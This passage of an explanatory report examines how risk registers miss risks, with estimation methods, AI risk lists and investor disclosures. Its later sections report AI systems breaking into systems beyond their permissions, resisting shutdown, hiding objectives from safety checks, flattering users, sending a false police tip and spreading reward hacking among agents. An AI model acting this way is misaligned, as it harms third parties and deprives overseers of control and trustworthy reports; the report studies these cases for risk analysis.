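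The team also handled connected risks separately. Earlier that April, the well had lost drilling fluid into the surrounding rock, so the engineers designed a cement job that would put less pressure on the rock. This reduced the risk of losing more fluid but increased the risk that the cement would fail to seal the well. The team then judged the job mainly by whether any fluid had been lost. None had, so they sent home the contractors who could have tested the cement. In a register with one row for each risk, the row for fluid loss would have looked like a success.

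BP had some warning of these weaknesses. In 2008 an internal review of its work in the Gulf found a "need for stronger major hazard awareness" and reported that engineers and operating staff did not fully understand the major hazards. BP introduced more robust procedures in 2010, but they were not in place for Macondo.

### Estimating what nobody has listed

Scoring the listed risks better can't make up for risks missing from the list. Krisper wants organisations to replace risk matrices with full probability estimates, but acknowledges that a missing factor is hard to detect with either method. But it is sometimes possible to estimate how much is missing without knowing what it is.

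The best-known way of doing this is the Good-Turing estimate. The mathematician Alan Turing devised it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It uses the events that have appeared only once so far:

$$P(\text{the next event is of a new type}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

The chance that the next harmful event will be of a type the company has never seen is about $n_1/N$, where $N$ is the number of events on record and $n_1$ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. If a company has recorded 100 events, and 12 types have occurred only once, that chance is about 12%.

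This works because 12 of the 100 events have no match, so if the events are shuffled, there is a 12% chance that the last one is of a type not seen in the other 99. If the next event comes from the same source as the first 100, it should be about as likely to be new.

If the company suffers 20 harms a year, it should expect about two of an unfamiliar kind next year. It can't plan for each one, but it can keep some money and staff time free. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people who guess the size of "all other problems" will guess far too low, so even a rough calculation is useful.

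The estimate assumes that each event is a separate draw from the same unchanging mix of types. If one storm causes ten of the 100 events, the company has fewer than 100 independent pieces of evidence. The estimate also assumes that staff record events consistently. A company that ignores odd little incidents will count too few types that occur only once and will think its list is more complete than it is. With only 100 events, the true figure could also easily be several percentage points higher or lower than the estimate.

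The estimate fails completely when the process that generates the events changes, because past events can only show how varied the old dangers were. Suppose an online shop has recorded 100 harms from selling and delivering goods, then starts lending money to customers. The calculation still gives 12%, although nearly every harm from lending would be new to the company. The spread of ransomware from 2018 would have invalidated an estimate based on earlier cyberattacks in the same way.

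The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides events into types. If it counts a burst pipe and a leaking roof as two types, each may appear once. If it calls both "water damage", that type appears twice. Merging the 12 single events into six pairs in this way could reduce the estimate from 12% to zero without preventing any events. If the company also defined types by building and hour, all 100 events would be unique and the estimate would be 100%. The company therefore has to choose its categories before doing the calculation and base them on a practical reason, such as whether two events need the same response.

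The 12% is a share of events, not of losses, so the unfamiliar events could account for 1% or 90% of the damage. A short record will also probably not contain very large losses, because they are usually rare. A disaster that happens once in 50 years on average has about a 90% chance of being absent from five years of data.

The calculation is also about the company's history rather than its register, and the two can differ. Staff can list a pandemic even if the company has never been through one, and they may have forgotten to add events that have already happened.

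### Comparing two teams' lists

Another method doesn't need a record of past events. The company asks two teams to list its risks separately, then uses the number of risks that appear on both lists to estimate the total. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark some fish, release them, and count how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose the first team lists 30 risks, the second lists 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30 risks, or 60%. If it also found about 60% of all the risks, then its 24 risks are about 60% of the total, so the total is about 40. Together the teams listed 36 different risks, so about four are still missing. The company also benefits immediately, because the first team found 12 risks that the second missed, and the second found six that the first missed.

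This calculation assumes that the teams are independent and that every risk is equally easy to think of, and neither is likely to be quite true. If both teams start from the same industry template, their lists will overlap more, and the estimate of what is missing will be too low. With 22 risks in common instead of 18, the estimated total falls to about 33, of which the teams have listed 32. They would seem to have found almost every risk, though the extra overlap might come only from the shared template.

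A risk that is hard for anyone to imagine will probably be missing from both lists, so the calculation will not include it. The teams should therefore start from different material. For example, one could work from records of past incidents, while the other, without seeing the existing register, traces how the company's systems depend on one another.

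## What do AI risk registers list, and does it match the incidents so far?

Comparing several teams' lists can reveal risks that individual teams missed. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere have done this for artificial intelligence (AI) by merging 74 published lists of AI risks into one database.

Other AI risk lists have narrower purposes. Regulators and AI developers keep short lists of possible catastrophes, and companies of every kind now warn their investors about AI. Hardly any of these lists are full risk registers, which give each risk a likelihood, an owner and a response. A risk covered at length in one list may be missing from another because the lists serve different purposes.

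### One list made from 74

The March 2026 version of the MIT AI Risk Repository lists 1,725 risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts such risks into seven domains: discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, problems in how people use computers (such as relying on them too much), socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of the AI systems themselves. The domains divide into 24 subdomains, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

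The repository is meant to provide a common vocabulary and a checklist. The same word often refers to different dangers in different lists. "Privacy" may mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or that a government uses AI to watch its citizens, and a company that has dealt with the first may have done nothing about the second.

The 74 lists covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, and individual lists covered between one and 20. A company that copied its register from a typical list would therefore miss two-thirds of the subjects. More than 75% of the lists covered failures of AI systems, but only 7% covered dangers from many AI systems interacting. Only two mentioned the welfare of AI systems, so there are probably other subjects that none of the lists included.

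Slattery and colleagues could place only 87% of the entries in a domain. The rest had too little detail or did not describe a risk. One entry, for example, read "Governance - Regulation", with no explanation of how regulation was dangerous.

The repository doesn't rank risks because it gives no likelihoods or severities, a limitation Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. A company that uses it still has to decide which of the 1,725 entries matter, the same kind of decision that HBOS and the UK's pandemic planners got wrong.

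### Short lists of severe risks

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names four severe risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, which means that humans can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Developers must also look for other severe risks.

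Large AI developers have similar lists in their frontier safety frameworks, policies that describe the severe risks the companies track and what they will do when a model reaches a set level of capability. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can improve itself. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

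Unlike the MIT repository, these frameworks pair each risk with a capability level and a response, such as safeguards that must be in place before release. But their lists are so short that they leave out nearly all everyday harm, including biased hiring software and most scams.

Whether that is a fault depends on how one measures coverage. Suppose that in one year AI causes 1,000 incidents costing $1 million each and one cyberattack costing $20 billion. A framework that lists only the cyberattack covers about 0.1% of the incidents but 95% of the losses, and in a year without such an attack it would cover none of either.

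### AI in annual reports

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of companies, using more than 30,000 US annual reports from over 7,000 of them. The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to 43% in reports for 2024.

Most of the increase came after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose sevenfold between 2022 and 2024, which implies that it was only about 6% in 2022. Companies also began writing about pandemics during a pandemic, but the two cases are not quite the same, because many companies had no AI products or AI-equipped competitors before 2022, so the risk itself was growing along with the number of warnings.

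More large companies now mention AI in their risk disclosures. Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi reviewed 434 S&P 500 companies in *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* and found that 273 (63%) had mentioned AI in their risk sections by April 2024. *2025 Risk Factor Hot Topics* (Ervine, 2025) reports that the law firm O'Melveny found such mentions in 86% of large companies' annual reports filed in 2025. The two samples differ, so the true increase may be somewhat larger or smaller. Because most large companies now mention AI, investors can't learn much from a mention about which ones are exposed to it.

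The risks listed are mostly what one would expect in a document for investors. In Kingsley and colleagues' sample, over 40% of companies warned that AI would worsen cyberattacks, and over 30% feared losing market share to competitors with better AI. A fifth warned that their own AI might be flawed, biased or harmful. Eleven companies admitted that their risk management might not reduce the risks from AI.

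Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also read the AI warnings of 50 companies closely. They chose ten of the largest technology companies, 20 at random, and 20 that had listed AI as a risk for the first time without mentioning it in their business descriptions. The average report had about 11 sentences on legal risks, such as new regulation, and eight on competition. It had five on risks to society, which included cyberattacks, fraud and unreliable systems, and two on reputation.

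None of the 50 companies mentioned job losses, environmental damage, dangerous capabilities, the effects of many AI systems interacting, or the spread of AI-generated falsehoods through public debate. Most of these harms would fall mainly on other people. The gap is still striking, because Alphabet was one of the 50 and its subsidiary Google DeepMind had published a framework about dangerous capabilities in May 2024. Alphabet had therefore listed the danger in one public document and apparently left it out of another. (The search found only sentences containing words such as "AI" or "machine learning", so it could have missed a few.)

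Much of the wording was generic. Meta warned that it could give "no assurance" that AI would improve its products, which any company could say of any new technology. The largest technology companies also tended to attribute harm to outsiders who might misuse their models or supply faulty data, and rarely to their own decisions. Cognizant, an IT services company, wrote a better entry. It explained that testing new AI for security, accuracy and bias is complex and could reduce its profit margins, a cost it could at least budget for.

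Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues called many of the warnings vague but did not measure this systematically, so it is uncertain how much of the text is boilerplate, and the 43% can't be divided into useful and useless warnings.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the prospectus for its stock market listing on October 26, 2026. A prospectus describes a company to potential investors and includes a risk section much like the one in an annual report.

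The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus has about 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It fills 93 of the document's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). SpaceX used 38 pages to describe its risks.

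Many of the entries are ordinary business risks. Anthropic relies on a small number of customers for much of its revenue and has promised to pay for large amounts of computing power, even if it turns out not to need it. The company also warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that a single disaster might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

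The filing mixes forecasts with reports of past events. The next table separates some of the forecasts from the reports, using quotations in Mills's and Ortutay's articles, Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), and ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

| Subject | Reported as having happened | Forecast as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without permission | Four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests | AI systems take harmful actions "independently and at scale" |
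| Resisting control | AI models, including Anthropic's, behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down | Very autonomous systems threaten humanity |
| Hiding behaviour | Models became better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives | Anthropic becomes less able to measure whether its models are aligned |
| Misuse | Attackers used AI in high-profile cyberattacks | Misuse in biology does even greater harm |
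| AI doing AI research | Models write a large and growing share of Anthropic's code | Misaligned models undermine safety research or damage the training of later models |
| Computing power | Anthropic underestimated how much it would need | It overestimates and pays for equipment that it barely uses |

Any later hit rate for this prospectus should exclude the middle column. That will be harder than it looks, because one sentence can belong in both columns. For example, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The court rulings against Alphabet and Facebook encourage this kind of wording.

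The past events still make the forecasts more informative. An investor who reads only that AI may act without permission cannot judge how likely that is. Four models have already entered other organisations' systems, which is evidence that the chance is not tiny. In one case, a model found a password and used it to gain administrator privileges. It then collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information.

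This case also shows why a scorer should decide in advance what counts as a match. The forecast about independent harmful action lists misalignment, mistakes in specifying what the system should do, and self-preservation as possible causes. Anthropic reported no evidence that the four models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. If another model acts as these four did next year, a generous scorer will say the forecast came true, but a strict one may find that none of these causes applies.

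The strongest entry is probably the one about Anthropic's own research. The company explained that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of its successors. The entry describes how the harm could happen and suggests a response, such as having people or unrelated systems check the models' work. It also covers a stage of development that other lists tend to neglect, since only 13% of the risks in the MIT repository arise before a system is released.

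The entry about existential risk is much weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentions the risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger. The wording supports this complaint, because Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company, which would be true even if its managers thought the concerns were foolish. Mills, by contrast, called the filing unusually candid. Both judgements are reasonable, because no earlier company seems to have warned investors of anything so extreme, but Anthropic's leaders have said more elsewhere.

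Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. The sample register that NIST published calculates exposure by multiplying likelihood by impact, and impact cannot exceed 1. A 25% chance of human extinction would therefore have an exposure of 25% and rank below the loss of a workstation left in a taxi, which has an exposure of 56%.

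A more basic criticism, made in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), is that the filing lists harm to the wrong people, because it presents job losses, rogue AI and concentrated power only as possible costs to Anthropic. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions that people may lose skills they no longer practise.

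Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, runs a rival list, the Register of AI Risks & Remedies, and so has an interest in showing what Anthropic left out. Its 103 entries record who suffered each harm and whether a remedy exists. Examples include people in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor who lost skills after relying on an algorithm, and Kenyan workers who had to label toxic content.

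This complaint is only partly fair to Anthropic's prospectus, because the SEC's rule covers risks to investors, and Amnesty International reported on the Dutch case in 2021, before Anthropic had anything to sell. But it is a valid criticism of how useful such documents are, since a complete prospectus can still contain very little about the harm that AI might do to a patient or an office worker.

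Chakravorti also suggested that Anthropic add a "Public Risk Statement" to the periodic reports that Delaware law already requires of it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that has to balance its shareholders' interests with the public's and report on how it has served the people it affects. The statement would explain, for instance, who checks an AI system's work and whether that person has the time and authority to overrule it.

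### Setting the lists beside recorded harm

The prospectus is less than two months old, so it is too early to check its forecasts. Researchers have made a broader comparison using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems reportedly caused harm or failed. Contributors submit reports, mostly from the news, and volunteer editors review them and group reports of the same incident.

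*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared these incidents with two sets of warnings. The first came from model cards, the short documents in which developers describe their models. In July 2024 the researchers downloaded 461,181 of these from the sharing site Hugging Face. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the risks and sort them into MIT's seven domains. Its results matched those of human readers for about 90% of the cards checked for extraction and 84% of the risks checked for sorting.

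The second set, which represented researchers' views, was an earlier version of the MIT repository with 967 risks. The 869 incidents came from a January 2025 version of the database.

Most developers had listed no risks. Only 64,116 of the model cards (14%) had a section on risk, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the template's request for information in place. The share of cards with a risk section had fallen from 17% in 2022, perhaps because many newer models are modified copies of older ones.

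The next table gives the percentage of each source that belongs to each domain.

| Domain | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44 | – | 27 |
| Failures of AI systems | 37 | – | 24 |
| Malicious use | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Privacy and security | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2 | 18 | 4 |
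| Overreliance and loss of human control over decisions | 0.6 | 7 | 2 |

The first two domains together total 81% for developers, 51% for incidents and about 40% for researchers. The researcher total is what remains after subtracting the other five figures.

Developers therefore wrote mainly about faults they could find by testing a model, such as biased answers or poor performance on long texts. These faults do cause harm. In one early entry in the database, a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. But developers rarely warned about what people might do with a model that worked well. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the incidents, while all forms of malicious use made up only 4% of developers' warnings.

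Even when developers listed misuse, the entry could be too vague to help. One card for a video-generation model gave the risk as "outputs realistic faces". It did not say who might misuse the faces or for what, so a developer reading it would not know what to change. A generous scorer could still say that the card anticipated an incident in which criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

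The share of space researchers gave to malicious use was closer to its share of incidents, but the share they gave to socioeconomic and environmental harm was over four times its share of incidents. Rao and colleagues did not treat this mismatch as a mistake. Such harms take longer to appear, and a list limited to harms already in the news would not be much use as a warning.

As of January 2025, the severe risks in the frontier safety frameworks were nearly absent from the incident record. Fraud and manipulation (15% of incidents) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (7%) accounted for almost all the malicious use, leaving very little for cyberattacks and weapons. AI systems that pursued their own goals accounted for less than 1% of incidents, or fewer than nine cases. By October 2026, Anthropic had reported both AI-assisted cyberattacks and models that had resisted shutdown. The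 frameworks deserve some credit for listing cyberattacks beforehand, although cyberattacks were not hard to predict.

### Why the percentages are not coverage

The comparison is useful, but it doesn't measure whether the lists anticipated the incidents. A list with one good entry on scams that use cloned voices anticipates those scams as well as a list with 50 such entries, but the second list would look like a better match in Rao and colleagues' table because a much larger share of its entries would be about malicious use.

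The MIT repository covers every incident if any entry in the same domain counts as a match, because the researchers assigned each incident to one of the seven domains and every domain contains many risks. The share of incidents that match an entry's mechanism is unknown, and finding it would require comparing the incidents with the entries one by one.

The dates are also a problem because most of the incidents happened before the researchers downloaded the model cards, so some developers may have added a warning after reading about the harm. A fairer test would compare the repository's first version, which appeared in August 2024 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025), with incidents that began later.

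Copying further distorts the developers' column. About 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others. Rao and colleagues kept the duplicates in this comparison to show how often developers gave each warning, but a developer who copies a whole card may not have considered its contents. If thousands of people copy one card that lists bias, bias will seem to worry thousands of developers.

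### How the incidents divide now

The database has grown quickly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* now sorts 1,600 reported incidents by type and severity. An undated count on the AI Incident Database's own site, also sorted automatically into MIT's domains, gives figures for the five largest:

| Domain | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 283 |
| Failures of AI systems | 261 |
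| Discrimination and toxic content | 219 |
| Misinformation | 109 |
| Privacy and security | 76 |

Malicious use comes first here, but it was third in Rao and colleagues' sample. Part of the change may reflect a real shift in the kinds of incidents that occur. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reports. If the shift is real, developers' neglect of misuse matters more now than at the time of Rao and colleagues' study.

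The two counts also used different automatic methods, and many incidents could reasonably go in more than one domain. For example, a deepfake that falsely showed a US congressman supporting a political party in Taiwan is both misinformation and malicious use. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026), which describes a tool that displays listed risks and incidents side by side, warns that each incident has only one domain even when it spans several. If the sorting program usually puts deepfakes under malicious use, the count for that domain will be higher and the count for misinformation lower, regardless of what people are actually doing.

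Over the same years, the share of incidents in which an AI system wasn't capable or reliable enough fell, but such failures didn't necessarily become rarer. If the database had 100 incidents in one year, 40 of them failures of this kind, and 400 incidents a few years later, 80 of them failures of this kind, the share would have halved from 40% to 20% while the number doubled. Newspapers may also have lost interest in chatbot mistakes because they are no longer surprising.

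### Harms that make the news

An incident usually enters the database only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI and tells a reporter, and a contributor then submits the story. Misuse is much more likely than slow or hidden harm to get through all these steps. A deepfake of a politician, for example, is easy to notice, has an obvious culprit and makes a good headline.

Suppose that in one year criminals use AI to cheat 1,000 people, and hiring software wrongly rejects another 1,000. Half the fraud victims realise what happened, but only 2% of the applicants learn that software was to blame. If reporters cover one in 20 of the cases that people notice, the database will contain 25 frauds and one wrongful rejection. Anyone comparing a risk list with this record would conclude that the list should give fraud 25 times as much space, even though the two harms affected the same number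 of people.

Some harms develop gradually, without a distinct event to report. A doctor who relies on an algorithm can slowly lose the ability to spot disease without it. A hospital would have to test its doctors regularly to find out, and if a patient later died because of a missed diagnosis, the report would probably describe a medical error rather than an AI incident. A gradual decline in the quality of people's jobs also has no single event to report.

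For this reason, the gap between socioeconomic harm's share of researchers' entries (18%) and its share of incidents (4%) is poor evidence that researchers worry about it too much. The gap on malicious use (17% of entries and 22% of incidents) is small enough that reporting alone could explain it. The finding that developers list malicious use less often than researchers do (4% of entries compared with 17%) is more secure, because it compares two lists and doesn't depend on news coverage.

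Laws that require companies to report AI incidents could fill some of the gaps, but Time notes that they apply only to the most serious cases. Court records and official investigations may help more. Chakravorti's register uses both, but a harm appears there only if it led to a court case or an investigation.

The database also can't show which harms did the most damage. One entry may describe a single person who lost some savings, and another a system that treated thousands of people unfairly. The automatic sorting rates severity, but according to the AI Incident Database, the ratings are comparable only within one type of harm. A severe loss of privacy and a severe injury may have the same score without being equally bad, so nobody can use these ratings to calculate loss-weighted coverage.

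Incidents inside AI companies are especially easy to miss. Four of Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems, and the public knows this because Anthropic disclosed it. If another developer had a similar incident, fixed the problem and told nobody, the database would have no record of it, and that developer's warning about unauthorised access would look like a false alarm.

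## Would a new kind of misalignment failure appear on a register?

Many AI risk lists mention misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims or showing behaviour that its developers did not intend. A company can easily add this class of failure to a register, but it is harder to tell whether the register would include a particular misalignment failure before anyone had seen it. The best available test is to look for such failures in lists written before they first appeared.

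Four cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to help answer this question. A model became broadly hostile after narrow training in programming, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, and cheating spread through teams of AI agents.

Two of the earlier lists come from researchers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five ways AI systems might cause accidents. A system might damage things its task doesn't mention, exploit flaws in how people score its work, learn the wrong lesson because people can't check it often enough, do harm while trying things out, or fail in conditions unlike its training. Dario Amodei, who worked at Google then, now runs Anthropic. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger and co-authors, 2021) listed 21 risks. The remaining lists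 are the frameworks and risk reports that the developers had in force when the failures occurred.

A register entry matches a failure's mechanism here if someone who had read only that entry could have designed a test for the failure. Four cases are far too few to estimate what share of failures registers cover, and they are a biased sample because failures that surprised nobody attract less attention.

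### Insecure code and hostile answers

In February 2025, Betley and co-authors published *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it a little further on 6,000 examples of programming help in which each answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and did not know about. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

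The effect depended on what the examples implied. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the training did not make the model hostile.

The 2016 paper is the only earlier list with a similar risk. It warned that a system trained in one setting may fail in another, such as a cleaning robot trained in an office and then used in a factory. A generous scorer could count that, but the paper describes a system that makes mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, and it would not have led readers to check whether training a model on bad code makes it call for enslaving people. Weidinger and co-authors' 21 risks don't include anything similar. OpenAI's framework at the time tracked cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models acting autonomously.

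Qi and co-authors had come closer in 2023, when they found that fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples, or even on harmless ones, made it more likely to answer dangerous requests. Betley's models differed in that they still refused many harmful requests but expressed hostile opinions that nobody had asked for.

It is usually impossible to know whether experts would have predicted a result, because they hear about it before anyone asks them. Betley and co-authors asked researchers beforehand, showing them a long list of possible findings that included the real ones and asking how surprising each would be. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and co-authors, 2025) reports that the survey revealed the result was highly unexpected. The researchers considered it unlikely even with it listed in front of them, so they would presumably have ranked it near the bottom of a register.

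The entry became useful once the effect had a name. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on real programming exercises also became misaligned in unrelated ways. Changing the instructions the model received during training reduced the effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. A developer could use those predictions to decide what to test.

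### The update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

Amodei and colleagues had described the cause rather precisely nine years earlier. Ideally, they wrote, a developer would train a system on how happy people would be after studying its work for hours. That takes too long, so developers use quicker signals, such as "does the user seem happy when they see the result?" They warned that the gap between the two would make it easier for a system to earn a good score without doing good work. OpenAI's update added a quick signal of this type, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down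 ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check.

Weidinger and co-authors had listed part of the consequence, that people may trust a humanlike system too much and rely on it unsafely. By 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues had shown that models tend to agree with their users, and that people's ratings can encourage this.

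OpenAI had revised its framework ten days before the update. The new version did not track flattery, and it no longer tracked persuasion either. But the company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update still passed the release checks:

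| Check before release | Result | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | People often like flattery |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the good figures |
| Safety tests that could block a release | No obstacle | They mostly concerned harm by malicious users |

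The user trial could not have worked as a safeguard because it had the same fault as the training signal. Users may well press thumbs-up when told that a reckless plan is brilliant. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI suspects that together they caused the problem.

By the classification used for the banks, OpenAI had listed this risk but not acted on it. A better list would not have helped much, because the company had already identified this type of failure, and had a good account of its mechanism and a written rule against the behaviour. It lacked a test whose result could delay a release. It has since added one for sycophancy, and has said that problems with a model's behaviour can now block a launch even when user metrics look good.

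### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described actions that Claude models took on real websites during tests and in the company's own work. A model exploited a software flaw to run commands on somebody's server. Models also submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions to reach data, and got around limits on a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the real-world impact of the cases minimal.

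The 2016 paper listed this class as "negative side effects". Its example was a robot that knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. The robot's goal includes only the task, so the robot gives no weight to anything else. This also explains most of how this failure happened, since Claude generally kept working on its task when it should have stopped.

Nakano and co-authors at OpenAI had already described part of the setting in December 2021 in *WebGPT*, a paper about a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and follow links. They noted that following a link can have side effects. They thought GPT-3 was nowhere near capable enough to exploit them dangerously, but that the risk would grow as models improved.

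Anthropic's formal lists cover much larger dangers than a false tip to the police. Sabotage was the main misalignment threat in the company's February *Risk Report* (2026). The August edition lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or corrupting decisions in a major government. A false tip fits none of them, and Anthropic did not intend the list to cover one. The company's less formal documents did better at anticipating this kind of failure, because the reports that accompany its new models had already included examples of reckless behaviour.

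The more serious break-ins that Anthropic later disclosed to investors show that a company can know about a type of failure and still not anticipate specific cases of it. In its September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate them". All four happened during hacking exercises in which the model was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The company had never tested a model on an exercise that both gave mixed signs about whether its surroundings were real and was impossible to solve within the permitted limits. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the behavior wasn't a new kind of misalignment, because earlier models had shown milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning.

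Anthropic's list included the class of failure but not the setting. When the company finally built the missing test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. At a rate of 80%, three independent runs would have had a 99% chance of revealing the problem, so the test was quite easy to run once somebody had thought of it. However, a simulated exercise may not show exactly what a model would do on the real internet.

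Anthropic also took time to decide what had happened. In July, it described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, since the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. After closer analysis, it decided that this reasoning was biased and that the behaviour was misaligned. A scorer would therefore have looked for a register entry about badly configured software in August, but one about misalignment by late September. The classification matters outside the company too. A critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later retreated from this.

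A simple precaution could have prevented the break-ins even if nobody had predicted them. Anthropic believes they would not have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. After the October findings, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. UBS's rivals had similar protection from their higher internal interest rates.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

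AI agents, systems that plan and use tools with little human direction, increasingly work in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether they learn from one another to cheat by reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

The agents had to solve programming problems. One of the tests that checked their code was faulty, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Some agents could also see a record of what their teammates had submitted. These are results for the model that Vaid used most, GPT-5.6 Luna:

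| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had checked it | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But other agents could still see the rejected code, and about a third of them cheated after reading it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

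Claude Opus 5.5 was not susceptible and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another team's experiments in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may depend on the task. The habit did not carry over to the networks' second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Amodei and colleagues (2016) listed reward hacking as one of their five problems and suggested a way to detect it. A developer could deliberately leave a weakness in the scoring and watch whether the system exploited it. Vaid's faulty test works similarly. But Amodei and colleagues considered one system at a time, and few of the lists in the MIT repository considered more than one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) did list harmful network effects, and Vaid cites three earlier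 studies from 2026 in which cheating passed between agents. Specialists had therefore only just learned of the mechanism by November 2026.

The developers' own lists left it out. In the introduction to its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic explicitly excluded sycophancy and test-hardcoding, in which a model writes code that just outputs the answer a test expects. This was reasonable for a report about catastrophes, because one agent that cheats on one test does little harm. Vaid's results suggest that this reasoning is weaker for a large team of agents, where a fault that looks minor in a single agent can become the normal way of working.

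A developer that tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have recorded a cheating rate of 7% and perhaps accepted the risk. If the register entry had described the mechanism, the developer would have known to test the model in teams and would have had an idea of how to respond. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and to 2 after two warnings.

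Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so nobody yet knows how often cheating spreads this way in ordinary use.

### Could anyone have used the earlier lists?

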